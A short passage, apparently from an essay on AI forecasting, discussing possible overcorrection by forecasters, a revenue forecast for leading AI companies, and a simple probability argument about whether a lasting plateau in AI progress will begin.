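The same caution applies to forecasters who have underestimated the pace of progress. Many have now raised their expectations sharply, and after a long series of underestimates they may overcorrect. Todd's review may already contain an example. He forecast that the leading AI companies would have revenue of $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, and he thinks this may be too high.

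No lasting plateau has begun since 2022, but how reassuring that is depends on how likely one seemed beforehand. Suppose the chance that one begins is the same every year. If it were 50 per cent, the chance of four years without a lasting plateau would be only about 6 per cent, so the record is strong evidence against that estimate. If it were 10 per cent, the chance would be 66 per cent, and the record is unsurprising. Someone who estimated 10 per cent in 2022 has little reason to change that estimate, which still implies about a one in three chance that a lasting plateau begins within the next four years.
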